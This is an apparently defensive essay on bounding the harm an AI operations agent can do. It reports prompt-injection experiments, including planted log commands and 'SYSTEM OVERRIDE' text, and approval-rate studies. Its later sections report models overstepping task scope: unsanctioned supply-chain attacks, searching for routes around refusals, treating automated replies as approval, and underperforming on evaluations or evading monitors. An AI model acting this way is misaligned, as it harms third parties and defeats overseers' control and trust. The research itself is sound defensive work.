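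A model can also do harm by withholding a change. Suppose an intruder is inside the web service and the correct repair is to close a port, but the agent reports that no action is necessary. The checker then has no proposal to refuse. *Poisoning the Watchtower* tested this with gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, which had to recommend responses to synthetic logs of attacks. In the strictest setup, the model could only choose one of three pre-written sentences. This prevented it from inventing commands, but one of the sentences recommended against acting, which was what the attacker wanted. A forged note from an administrator led the model to choose that sentence for 20% of the malicious logs, and text imitating the log's structure did so for 10%.

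The same experiments show how a false diagnosis can go unnoticed. In 96% of cases where the model wrote free-form summaries without any defences, text imitating the log's structure made it omit the attack, soften it or conclude that nothing needed doing. The model rarely called the log benign, so a filter that searched for "benign" would have missed nearly all of these summaries. A team that relies on such a summary looks for the fault in the wrong place, and the changes it makes there may all be permitted. A separate alarm that goes off when errors continue after the agent has closed an incident would catch some of these cases, but it would miss an intruder who causes no errors.

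### Requests that create new authority

The formulas above treat $A$ as fixed, but some permitted actions enlarge it. A server on AWS can run under a role, and programs on that server can then use the role's permissions. Suppose the web-service agent asks for an eleventh server, and the server comes with a role that can read the customer database. The request looks like routine scaling. But the agent can also propose which software version the server runs, so it now has an indirect way to use permissions that nobody meant to give it. If $G(a, s)$ stands for the actions that become possible because of action $a$, then

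$$A_{t+1} = A_t \cup G(a_t, s_t)$$

A limit on the worst action in today's set is therefore no guarantee about tomorrow's.

This can happen without any attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an internal incident in which someone asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check detected the mismatch and stopped it.

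Cloud providers already guard against one version of the problem. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, note that AWS requires separate permissions to launch a server and to attach a particular role to it, and that Google Cloud has a similar requirement. The company can therefore let the broker launch web servers with only one weak role, which may be enough for the web service.

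Zhu and Wang discuss approved requests that return something more powerful than anyone expected. In their example, a task may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only server. The provider delivers a server at the right price, and every check on the purchase passes, but the server comes with an administrator's credential and access to the outside network. A budget also does not limit free resources, so an agent that may have one worker could enrol four free ones under four aliases. If the company cancels a purchase, the refund does not destroy a credential that came with it.

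Zhu and Wang propose quarantining each new resource that a request returns. The broker holds the resource where the agent cannot use it, reads its actual permissions from the provider, and releases it only if the agent's total authority would stay within set limits. These limits can cover combinations of permissions, for instance by letting an agent read sensitive data or publish externally, but not both. Their reference implementation accepted all 20 legitimate test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, which mostly confirms that the code follows the design. The method works only for types of resource that someone has described to the system beforehand. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that, in the general model of access control, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a party can ever acquire a given right.

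### How much harm to expect

The worst case describes what a model could do, but a company also wants to know what will probably happen. A rough estimate multiplies four factors:

$$\text{expected loss} = N \times p \times q \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $p$ the share in which the model proposes the harmful change, $q$ the share of those proposals that the checks allow, and $d$ the average damage from an allowed change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stranger plants 1,000 log entries, the model proposes the harmful change in response to 5% of them, and the checks allow 8% of those proposals. That gives 50 proposals and 4 harmful changes. An adversarial model would propose harmful changes without any injected instructions, so $p$ would be 100%. If it made 1,000 attempts and the checks still allowed 8%, 80 harmful changes would get through.

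Both figures leave out retries. If each planted entry has an independent 0.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 succeeds is $1 - 0.996^{1000}$, or about 98%. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues argue that a residual success rate of a few percent is too high for irreversible actions, though it might be acceptable for the quality of a model's text.

Retries also make the 8% less meaningful. Fixed rules give the same answer to the same request in the same state, so 8% means that about one in twelve of the harmful proposals is permitted. An attacker who discovers which ones get through can stop trying the others, and $q$ then approaches 100%. An adversarial model that can see which of its proposals fail can do this even more easily. The owner then has to plan for the worst case instead of the average.

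Experiments on models measure $p$. Shah's harness recorded commands without running them, so its results concern attempts, as do those of *Poisoning the Watchtower*. Tests of enforcement software measure $q$, but only for the bad requests the testers thought of. A security test of a live platform shows whether an attack succeeds from start to finish, so it measures $p$ and $q$ together. Incidents give the best evidence about $d$. The number of attempts, $N$, depends on who wants to attack the company, so it has to come from the company's own logs or from incident records.

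Hossain and colleagues measured both $p$ and $q$ in one experiment. They put two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, through 120 malicious runs each, once with every request approved automatically and once with their monitor blocking whatever it flagged or could not assess. The Llama agent proposed an unsafe action in 58 runs, so $p$ was 48%. Of these actions, 52 took effect without the monitor and 6 with it, so $q$ fell from about 90% to about 10%. The Qwen agent proposed an unsafe action in 64 runs, of which 58 took effect without the monitor and 7 with it. With the monitor, each agent completed 4 fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Current frontier models would probably have a lower $p$ in this test, but a more capable model may well not lower $q$, which depends on the monitor and on the requests the model makes.

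### Asking a human

The usual proposal is to have a person approve each change. In the formula, approval is another filter within $q$, and how much it helps depends on what the reviewer can see.

When the web-service agent proposes 40 servers, the reviewer sees the operation, the target and the number, which are reliable because the broker will execute exactly those values. The reviewer also sees the model's explanation, perhaps that traffic has doubled since noon, but a hostile or manipulated model will write one that fits the proposal. A careful reviewer can check the traffic graph separately, but will find it much harder to notice evidence that the model left out or a better repair that it passed over. The reviewer never sees a change that the model withholds. If the logs contain a planted diagnosis, checking the explanation against them can appear to confirm it.

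Many approval prompts show less than this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code is in the script.

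Three experiments measured how often people approved harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four kinds of approval screen per volunteer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) recorded decisions on agent actions that went beyond the task, under three permission arrangements. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command.

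| Study | What the reviewer had | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description of the action | 55.0% |
| | The exact values in the request | 43.3% |
| | The values, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% |
| | The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Prompts in a human-in-the-loop mode | 40.3% |
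| | Prompts in an automatic mode | 46.1% |
| | Prompts alongside rules the user wrote in advance | 66.8% |
| Anthropic | A command shown during coding work | 86.4% |

Applied to the invented example, these rates would leave between 19 and 69 of the adversarial model's 80 harmful changes.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, better information was associated with better but slower decisions. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description, 38.6 with the full log and 33.2 with the consequence screen. It is uncertain whether the consequence screen stops more harmful requests than the log, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with both the log and the consequence screen.

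The studies differ too much for a direct comparison. Half of the requests that Hossain's volunteers saw were harmful, which probably kept them alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session, which is closer to real work, but they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The 66.8% for users with their own rules counts only the actions that still triggered a prompt under those rules, so it doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless.

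Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic sells the product that includes this reviewer, so an independent replication would be valuable. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't show that users approve carelessly. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a command that follows dozens of others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue and delivery pressure. It also describes someone who refused several requests, then saw the agent continue with another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected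 the boundary.

The web-service team would therefore do better to require fewer approvals and give the reviewer more information for each one. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, its values, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of what the user delegated. The reviewer should also be able to approve the request once, narrow it or edit its values.

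He and Yu use their risk score to decide which changes need human approval. In their tests, this cut human approvals by 68.2% compared with sending every change to a person, with an unsafe admission rate of 0.4%. In 96.8% of cases, the score matched the level of review that experts would have chosen. They acknowledge that people under pressure may still approve careless changes. In their example levels, firewall changes need human signatures, but automatic scaling and rollbacks normally need approval only from the panel of models. For the web service, this means that a cut from 10 servers to 4, or a return to a vulnerable release, might never reach a human.

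### Limits on speed, spending and irreversible changes

The owner can also limit how fast harm accumulates, for example by letting the agent change the number of servers by at most two an hour. Going from 10 to 4 then takes three proposals over at least two hours, which gives someone time to notice. But going from 10 to 20 in a surge takes at least four hours, which is too slow to help much. It would be better to let the agent add servers quickly and remove them slowly, since a shortage can cause an outage, while extra servers only waste money. A rate limit doesn't prevent harm that takes only one action, such as a single export of the logs.

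A spending cap limits the waste. If the agent may spend at most 100 dollars a day above normal, the proposal for 40 servers can no longer add 360 dollars a day. The cap does not prevent harm that adds no spending, such as opening a port or cutting the service to 4 servers, which would save the company 72 dollars a day.

In a staged rollout, a new version goes to one server first, and to the others only if that server stays healthy. This catches versions that crash or slow the service down, but not an old database version with a published vulnerability, which may run normally on every server until somebody attacks it.

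Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese phone company, has used several such limits together in its live network. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, describe a system that forecasts demand and shuts down parts of the radio network to save energy. On 4G it can reduce the transmitting antennas from four to two, and on 5G it can lock or unlock cells. If performance indicators get worse, the system reverses the change, and after repeated failures it opens a ticket for engineers. An outside assessment supports the claim that this loop is in use, but it did not validate the network's performance or the decisions of language-model agents. The system reverses a change only if the harm appears in the performance data, which it collects every 15 minutes.

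It makes sense to scrutinize changes most closely when they are hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that classifies actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The gate refuses forbidden actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. Categories that are too coarse make the gate block safe actions, while categories that are too fine are hard to maintain. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the approval prompt should show whether the user could recover from the action.

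Undoing a change doesn't always undo the harm. The company can close a port, but an intruder may already have come in through it. It can restore the missing servers, but some of the customers who saw errors will have gone elsewhere. It cannot recall a log file that it has sent to someone. In He and Yu's design, revoking an approval also stops only the changes that the broker has not yet made.

The model also should not decide when to undo a change. If the web-service agent controls rollbacks, an adversarial model can leave a bad change in place or reverse a good one, such as a recent security update. An independent measurement can trigger the rollback instead, as in Rakuten's network, provided the agent cannot alter the measurement software.

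## Experiments on models: how often they attempt the harmful action

### Planted commands in cloud logs

LogJack, which Shah ran in April 2026, is close to the web-service agent's situation. Shah wrote 42 texts in the form of application logs, error reports, output from automated software builds and records of account activity, and stored them as real AWS resources among realistic entries. Ten were harmless controls. Of the 32 attacks, six were meant to make the agent run the attacker's own code, and the rest were meant to make it do such things as widen permissions, copy data or change a setting.

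Some attacks were crude and used the phrase "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Others read like ordinary operations text. One contained a permission error, followed by a "resolution" with a made-up procedure number and a command that attaches a very powerful policy to a production role. Shah also split some commands over several lines or hid them in structured data.

Eight models processed each text five times under each of three sets of instructions, for 160 attack trials per model and condition. In the active condition, the model could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The passive condition added an order to report findings and not execute any fixes. In the encouraged condition, the instructions told the model to execute any fix it identified. Shah counted how often the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word, and how often the model issued any dangerous command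 at all. None of the commands ran, so all the figures count attempts.

| Model | Planted command, active | Any dangerous command, active | Planted command, passive | Any dangerous command on harmless logs, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
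| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but in 31 of its 160 trials it issued a different dangerous command of its own. It issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials on harmless logs, so the planted text probably contributed. Sonnet flagged an injection in 115 of the 160 trials, but flagging wasn't enough to prevent the dangerous commands.

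Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs (9 of 50 trials) than on the attacks (25 of 160). About 14 of those 25 were the planted command, so the attack seems to have changed which dangerous command Opus issued more than how often it issued one. Some of the harmless logs described an old incident and the steps that had fixed it, to test whether a model would repeat them. Llama issued dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless trials, so it is unsafe for this job even without an attack.

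The style of the attack made a large difference. GPT-4o resisted one crude attack in all five trials and followed the one with the made-up procedure number in all five. Devstral justified a planted command with the words "The resolution is documented in the logs". Gemini recognized one attack as suspicious and removed the address it would have sent data to, but then carried out the rest, which changed a production setting.

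In the six attacks meant to run the attacker's code, Gemini attempted to run it in 29 of 30 active trials and all 30 encouraged ones. Neither Claude model attempted it in any condition.

When told not to execute fixes, most models attempted the harmful action at a rate of zero or near zero. This result is less reassuring for an agent that only proposes changes, because Shah counted commands. A report that recommended the planted command as the repair would have counted as a success for the model, yet the MySQL attack by Pasquini and colleagues requires only such a recommendation.

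Shah also tested filters meant to catch injections before the model acts on them. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks, the crudest, and Google's caught none. An open-source classifier caught one and raised a false alarm on a harmless log. AWS's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls. The filters recognized the same attacks once Shah removed the log formatting, so timestamps and service names were apparently enough to make a malicious command look normal. The filter that Pasquini and colleagues built has a better chance, because it sanitizes text that visitors could have written without having to judge whether it is an attack.

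LogJack has clear limits. Shah wrote all the attacks alone, identified dangerous commands with simple text patterns, and tested no commercial operations agent. The 95% interval for Sonnet's 0% rate extends to 2.3%, but it treats the 160 trials as independent, although they were 32 texts run five times each. If all five repeats of a text always came out the same way, the effective sample size would be 32 and the upper limit about 11%. Several of the models were already old when Shah tested them, and Anthropic has since released the 5 and 5.5 generations of Claude.

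### Cheap models and flagships

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarizes a companion benchmark of 27 models, in which the mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagships. A trial counted as a successful attack if the model attempted an unauthorized action, even though the harness blocked any real effect. The results suggest that running an operations agent on a cheap model is risky, although a company has a good reason to do so because the agent may read logs around the clock.

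That is a difference of about a factor of three, but the summary gives no paired confidence interval for it, and both groups contain models with unusually high rates. Among the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action in every trial. Among the flagships, Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it, and GLM-5.2 did in 8.7% of trials. Price is therefore a weak guide to how a particular model will behave.

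Newer cheap models may also be catching up with frontier models in resisting prompt injection. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work, in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it largely matched the company's frontier models in coding and computer-use tests against attackers who adapted to it. It did less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate benchmark, mostly when it had to operate a graphical screen, which an agent that reads logs and proposes changes through structured tools never has to do.

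Mellafe Zuvic also compared two wordings of the same attack. The naive wording was just a request for the dangerous action, while the other described the action as necessary for the user's task.

| Model | Naive wording | Wording that fits the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |

The increase was statistically significant for all three. Testing Gemma with only naive attacks would have produced a perfect score. The MySQL attack uses the more effective kind of wording, offering the agent a fix for the fault it is investigating.

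A model with a low average attempt rate can still be vulnerable in particular scenarios. Latam-GPT, a model built on Llama 3.1, attempted only 4% of the task-fitting attacks in Spanish, but in a separate Spanish scenario about payments, it attempted an unauthorized payout in all 10 trials. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's enforcement program, refused these attempts. All these tests used one author's attacks and a single exchange with the model, whereas an operations agent works over many rounds.

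### The developers' own figures

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, a document that reports its safety tests. Several recent cards use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that collects injections from its own attack arena. The attacks try to redirect an agent toward harmful actions such as stealing data or making unauthorized payments. Testers give the attacker several attempts at each harmful goal and report how often at least one succeeds. If attempts at goal $i$ succeed independently with probability $p_i$, the rate over $m$ goals and $k$ attempts is

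$$ASR(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the result for 1,810 attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July.

| Model | Whose card | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
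| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | not given | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | not given | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not given | 8.5% |

The table shows that each company improved on its own earlier model, but not that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra, because the two companies' figures are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in one card and 27.0% in the other, perhaps because the companies used different sets of attacks. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, so the 8.5% measures the model and safeguards together.

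Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is the newest card with an injection comparison for a large Claude model. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Refusing malicious requests is a separate behavior, and Opus 5.5 did it less often than any other model compared in Anthropic's agent tests.

OpenAI also attacked Astra with GPT-Red, a model it trained to write attacks. When the malicious instructions arrived in outside material, about one attack in 480 succeeded against Astra (99.79% resisted), compared with one in 27 against its predecessor (96.23% resisted). OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so a different kind of attacker might do better.

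Older figures show why the number of attempts matters. Against Claude Opus 4.5, a very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those figures would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some goals are easy to reach and others are still not reached after 100 attempts. The average doesn't show which kind the web-service agent faces, but a stranger who can send it 100 malformed requests can find out.

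The setting matters even more. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical screen without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command in LogJack, but VentureBeat cites a later card in which 50.7% of attempts succeeded against it in a browser test without safeguards. Sonnet's zero in LogJack, which comes from Shah's 32 attacks on a log reader, may therefore not hold for other attacks or settings.

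In the same browser test, safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that they reduced the rate for Opus 5 to zero across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. A company that builds its own harness around the model may not get all of this protection, so it should test the model and harness together.

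### The case for relying on the model

These results support a serious argument for making the model the main defence. Fixed rules can't stop harmful actions within the agent's permissions without also refusing useful ones. A model that ignores planted text prevents the harm that injection would cause. It won't be tricked into recommending a vulnerable MySQL version, or into requesting 4 servers when the service needs 10. Nobody has to foresee the harmful value or write a rule against it, and the company doesn't have to accept false denials.

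The model can also use context that simpler software lacks. In LogJack, Sonnet 4.6 flagged an injection in 72% of trials, while the best filters caught one attack in 32. Models are improving quickly. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded within ten attempts about a third of the time. A few generations later, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts only 2% of the time, although Gray Swan's attacks may have changed between the two tests.

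Improvements of this size greatly reduce expected loss, which is proportional to the chance that the model proposes the harmful change. In the invented example with 1,000 planted log entries, lowering that chance from 5% to 0.2% would reduce the expected number of harmful changes from 4 to 0.16, and the probability of at least one from about 98% to 15%, without any change to the rules. Log reading is also more like coding and tool use, where models do best, than like browsing. If accidental mistakes and casual attackers were the only dangers, a good model with modest permissions might be enough for many companies.

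But a determined attacker can use attacks that aren't in the benchmark. When OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, it reported that its latest models scored too well on the common robustness tests for those tests to reveal further progress, and that its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red. Outside researchers found something similar in coding agents. In *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 refused a harmful request stated plainly but carried out the same request in a stronger attack.

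A low rate against known attacks therefore shows that those attacks no longer work well, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how well a new attack could work. A rule that blocks opening port 22 to the internet works the same way however an attacker words the log entry. The sensible course is to use the most robust model available and still choose the permitted actions as though an injection will eventually succeed.

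LogJack's figures also can't show how much harm would get past such a rule, because its action tools accepted any cloud or shell command, while the web-service agent can propose only three kinds of change. Most of Shah's attacks, such as attaching a policy to a role, would fall outside those three. Shah makes the same point and recommends narrow tools, human confirmation of changes and a check on each command. But Shah's patterns for recognizing dangerous commands would have missed a needless cut in the number of servers.

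### Models that exceed their task without an attacker

Models sometimes take unauthorized actions even without a prompt injection. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published in September 2026. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. AISI gave the models a security exercise in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked software outside the exercise's scope.

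GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still did it occasionally. AISI tested a version from before the public release and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Completing an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to attempt it, so part of the increase may come from Astra being more capable.

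Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This is a good reason to keep approval outside the model. A credential broker checks for a valid signature on the specific change, so the model's interpretation of an ambiguous reply doesn't matter.

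Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's earlier cyber evaluations at least sometimes tried an action outside its scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. In a separate exercise on the live internet, AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases with minimal real-world impact, including Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.

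OpenAI's own tests rank its two models in the opposite order. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, OpenAI's announcement reported that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket criticizes the announcement for leaving out independent results that suggest the opposite.

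OpenAI also tested the models in simulated workplaces, with deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It measured unintended outcomes such as leaked data or unauthorized payments, with and without a policy on when the model should ask for confirmation.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unintended outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
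| Weakened security, without the policy | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Leaked data, with the policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or refusal (separate test) | 64% | 19% |

The last row is relevant to least privilege because it includes models that had just received an "access denied" error. Even the better model looked for another route in about a fifth of those runs. Most of the situations were low-stakes and OpenAI had switched off its system-level safeguards, but the result shows why a design has to close every route to the cloud interface, not just the obvious one. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated programs wider permissions than they needed.

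OpenAI's and AISI's results probably differ because their tests presented different temptations, not because either made a mistake. OpenAI warns that a result of zero in one test does not establish that Astra will respect every boundary elsewhere.

### Why injection rates can't certify a model

A model's score on an injection test is a poor guide to whether it will attack systems that nobody asked it to touch. Astra did much better than Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 8.5% against 27.0%, but much worse in AISI's simulation, at 29.2% against 6.3%. The conditions differed, since Astra had its safeguards on in only one of the tests. Even so, a company that had chosen Astra for its resistance to injection would have learned nothing about its tendency to make such attacks.

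Overreaching on an assigned task is also less serious than deliberate sabotage. A model poisoned to misbehave only when it sees a certain build number could score zero on LogJack, as Sonnet 4.6 did, with an equally reassuring confidence interval.

Testing directly for harmful aims is better, but a capable model may be able to hide them. OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without its monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do.

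Newer models would also be more dangerous opponents. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version to which OpenAI's September injection figures no longer apply, took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra did too, but more slowly. The simulated company had no security staff to respond, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. An operations agent with the same abilities could find a gap in its permissions without a planted log entry.

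## Experiments on the enforcement software

Engineers can test a check outside the model by sending harmful requests themselves, without waiting for a model to misbehave. Such tests estimate what share of harmful requests the check allows and, if the testers also send ordinary requests, how much legitimate work it refuses. He and Yu ran fault tests of this kind on their Sovereign Execution Broker. Other developers have tested a vault for keys, a check on the values in each tool call, and an approval system designed to resist an adversarial agent.

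### Looking for a key that should not be there

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, the credential broker their company makes. An agent's code runs in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and can read only a list of connectors. Each connector is the vault's record of one outside service and its key. The vault adds the key only to requests sent to that service's address.

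The researchers ran their own code in the sandbox and looked for the key wherever a program would normally find one. One experiment used a connector for GitHub and the other used one for FRED, an economic data service. The researchers wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand. The sandbox had 20 environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program), and none had a name or value that looked like a secret. The 12 files where such keys are usually stored did not exist. The code prepared a request to GitHub that contained no key, yet GitHub accepted it and returned the account's identity. The vault must therefore have added the key after the request left the program.

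They also sent requests to services the GitHub key was not meant for. Three echo services, which return a copy of whatever they receive, sent back no key. OpenAI's API returned a missing-authentication error, so the vault had not attached the GitHub key there either. The metadata services of AWS and Google Cloud, another possible source of credentials, did not respond within six seconds. A sandbox with no network connection would also leak nothing, but the successful GitHub call showed that this one was connected.

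All 16 probes gave the expected result, but the FRED connector did not work. FRED expects the key as a URL parameter, but the connector put it in a header, so FRED rejected the call. The researchers scored this separately from the security probes because no key leaked. The connector failed closed, meaning the fault blocked access rather than allowing it. The mistake could still be serious for an operations team that discovered it during an outage.

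The sixteen probes were a small functional test that the vendor ran in its own account. The researchers did not attack an agent with prompt injection. They also did not test redirects, in which a server sends the caller to another address, or what happens when someone takes over the service that a connector points to. They searched for keys in common formats, so they could have missed keys in unusual formats. The study did not cover how the vault encrypts stored keys or separates customers.

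Kenney and colleagues lowered their score for indirect prompt injection from 25 to 12 on a 25-point risk scale, based on their own judgement. This drop is harder to justify than the smaller one for connectors with too many permissions, because an injected agent can still send GitHub a harmful request through a working connector, and the vault will add the key. They suggest running a standard injection benchmark against an agent that uses the vault, which would replace the 12 with a measurement.

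### Frameworks that check the tool and not the value

Most developers build agents on a framework, a software library that passes the model's tool calls to the code that performs them. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for code that checks the specific values in a tool call before it runs and blocks the call if those values are not allowed.

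The audit found that LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit do not check by default whether the values in a model's tool call came from an attacker. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool's name in a list and run the matching code. They may also check that the values have the right form, but an attacker's account number can be well formed too. Stripe's toolkit restricts operations more. According to Stripe, the available tools depend on the permissions of the key that a developer configures. Within those permissions, the toolkit forwards the amount, the customer and other values as the model wrote them. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may check more.

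LangChain's *human in the loop* describes a component that compares each tool call with a policy and can pause the call until a person approves, edits or rejects it. This component is not on by default, so the developer has to add and configure it. Mellafe Zuvic therefore presents the gap as a documented design choice that leaves the check to the developer, rather than as a vulnerability. If the web-service team builds its firewall tool on one of these frameworks and adds no check, the tool will accept any port and any range of addresses.

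In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed tool call in place of a compromised model's output. The call changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal route executed it in a mock payment system. ScopeGate, the check that Mellafe Zuvic built, refused the same call because the account was not on the merchant's list.

### How ScopeGate decides

ScopeGate first refuses any tool that is not in the operator's policy. It then compares restricted values, such as the payout account, with the approved ones. For payments, it next checks the amount. A call that changes something may also need an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the system recognize a repeated request and avoid performing it twice. ScopeGate allows the call only if it passes every stage, and refuses it if ScopeGate's own code hits an error.

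The check on amounts contained a bug in an early prototype. Computers have a special value, NaN or "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN comes out false. A rule that refuses an amount if it is greater than the ceiling will therefore let NaN through. Mellafe Zuvic's test suite found this, and the corrected rule states what an acceptable amount $a$ looks like, with $c$ as the ceiling:

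$$\text{finite}(a) \wedge 0 \leq a \leq c$$

NaN is not a finite number, so ScopeGate now refuses it. The check on the number of servers should likewise allow only whole numbers from 8 to 14, because a rule that only refuses numbers above 14 can let through a value nobody anticipated.

After the fix, ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorized calls in a hand-written suite. Mellafe Zuvic then had another model, GLM-5.2, attack it for 40 rounds and told the attacker why each call had failed. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the attacker's unauthorized calls and allowed its 2 legitimate ones. The other 9 calls were malformed. In a separate test with two models, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

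Zeros from such small tests leave a lot of room. If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

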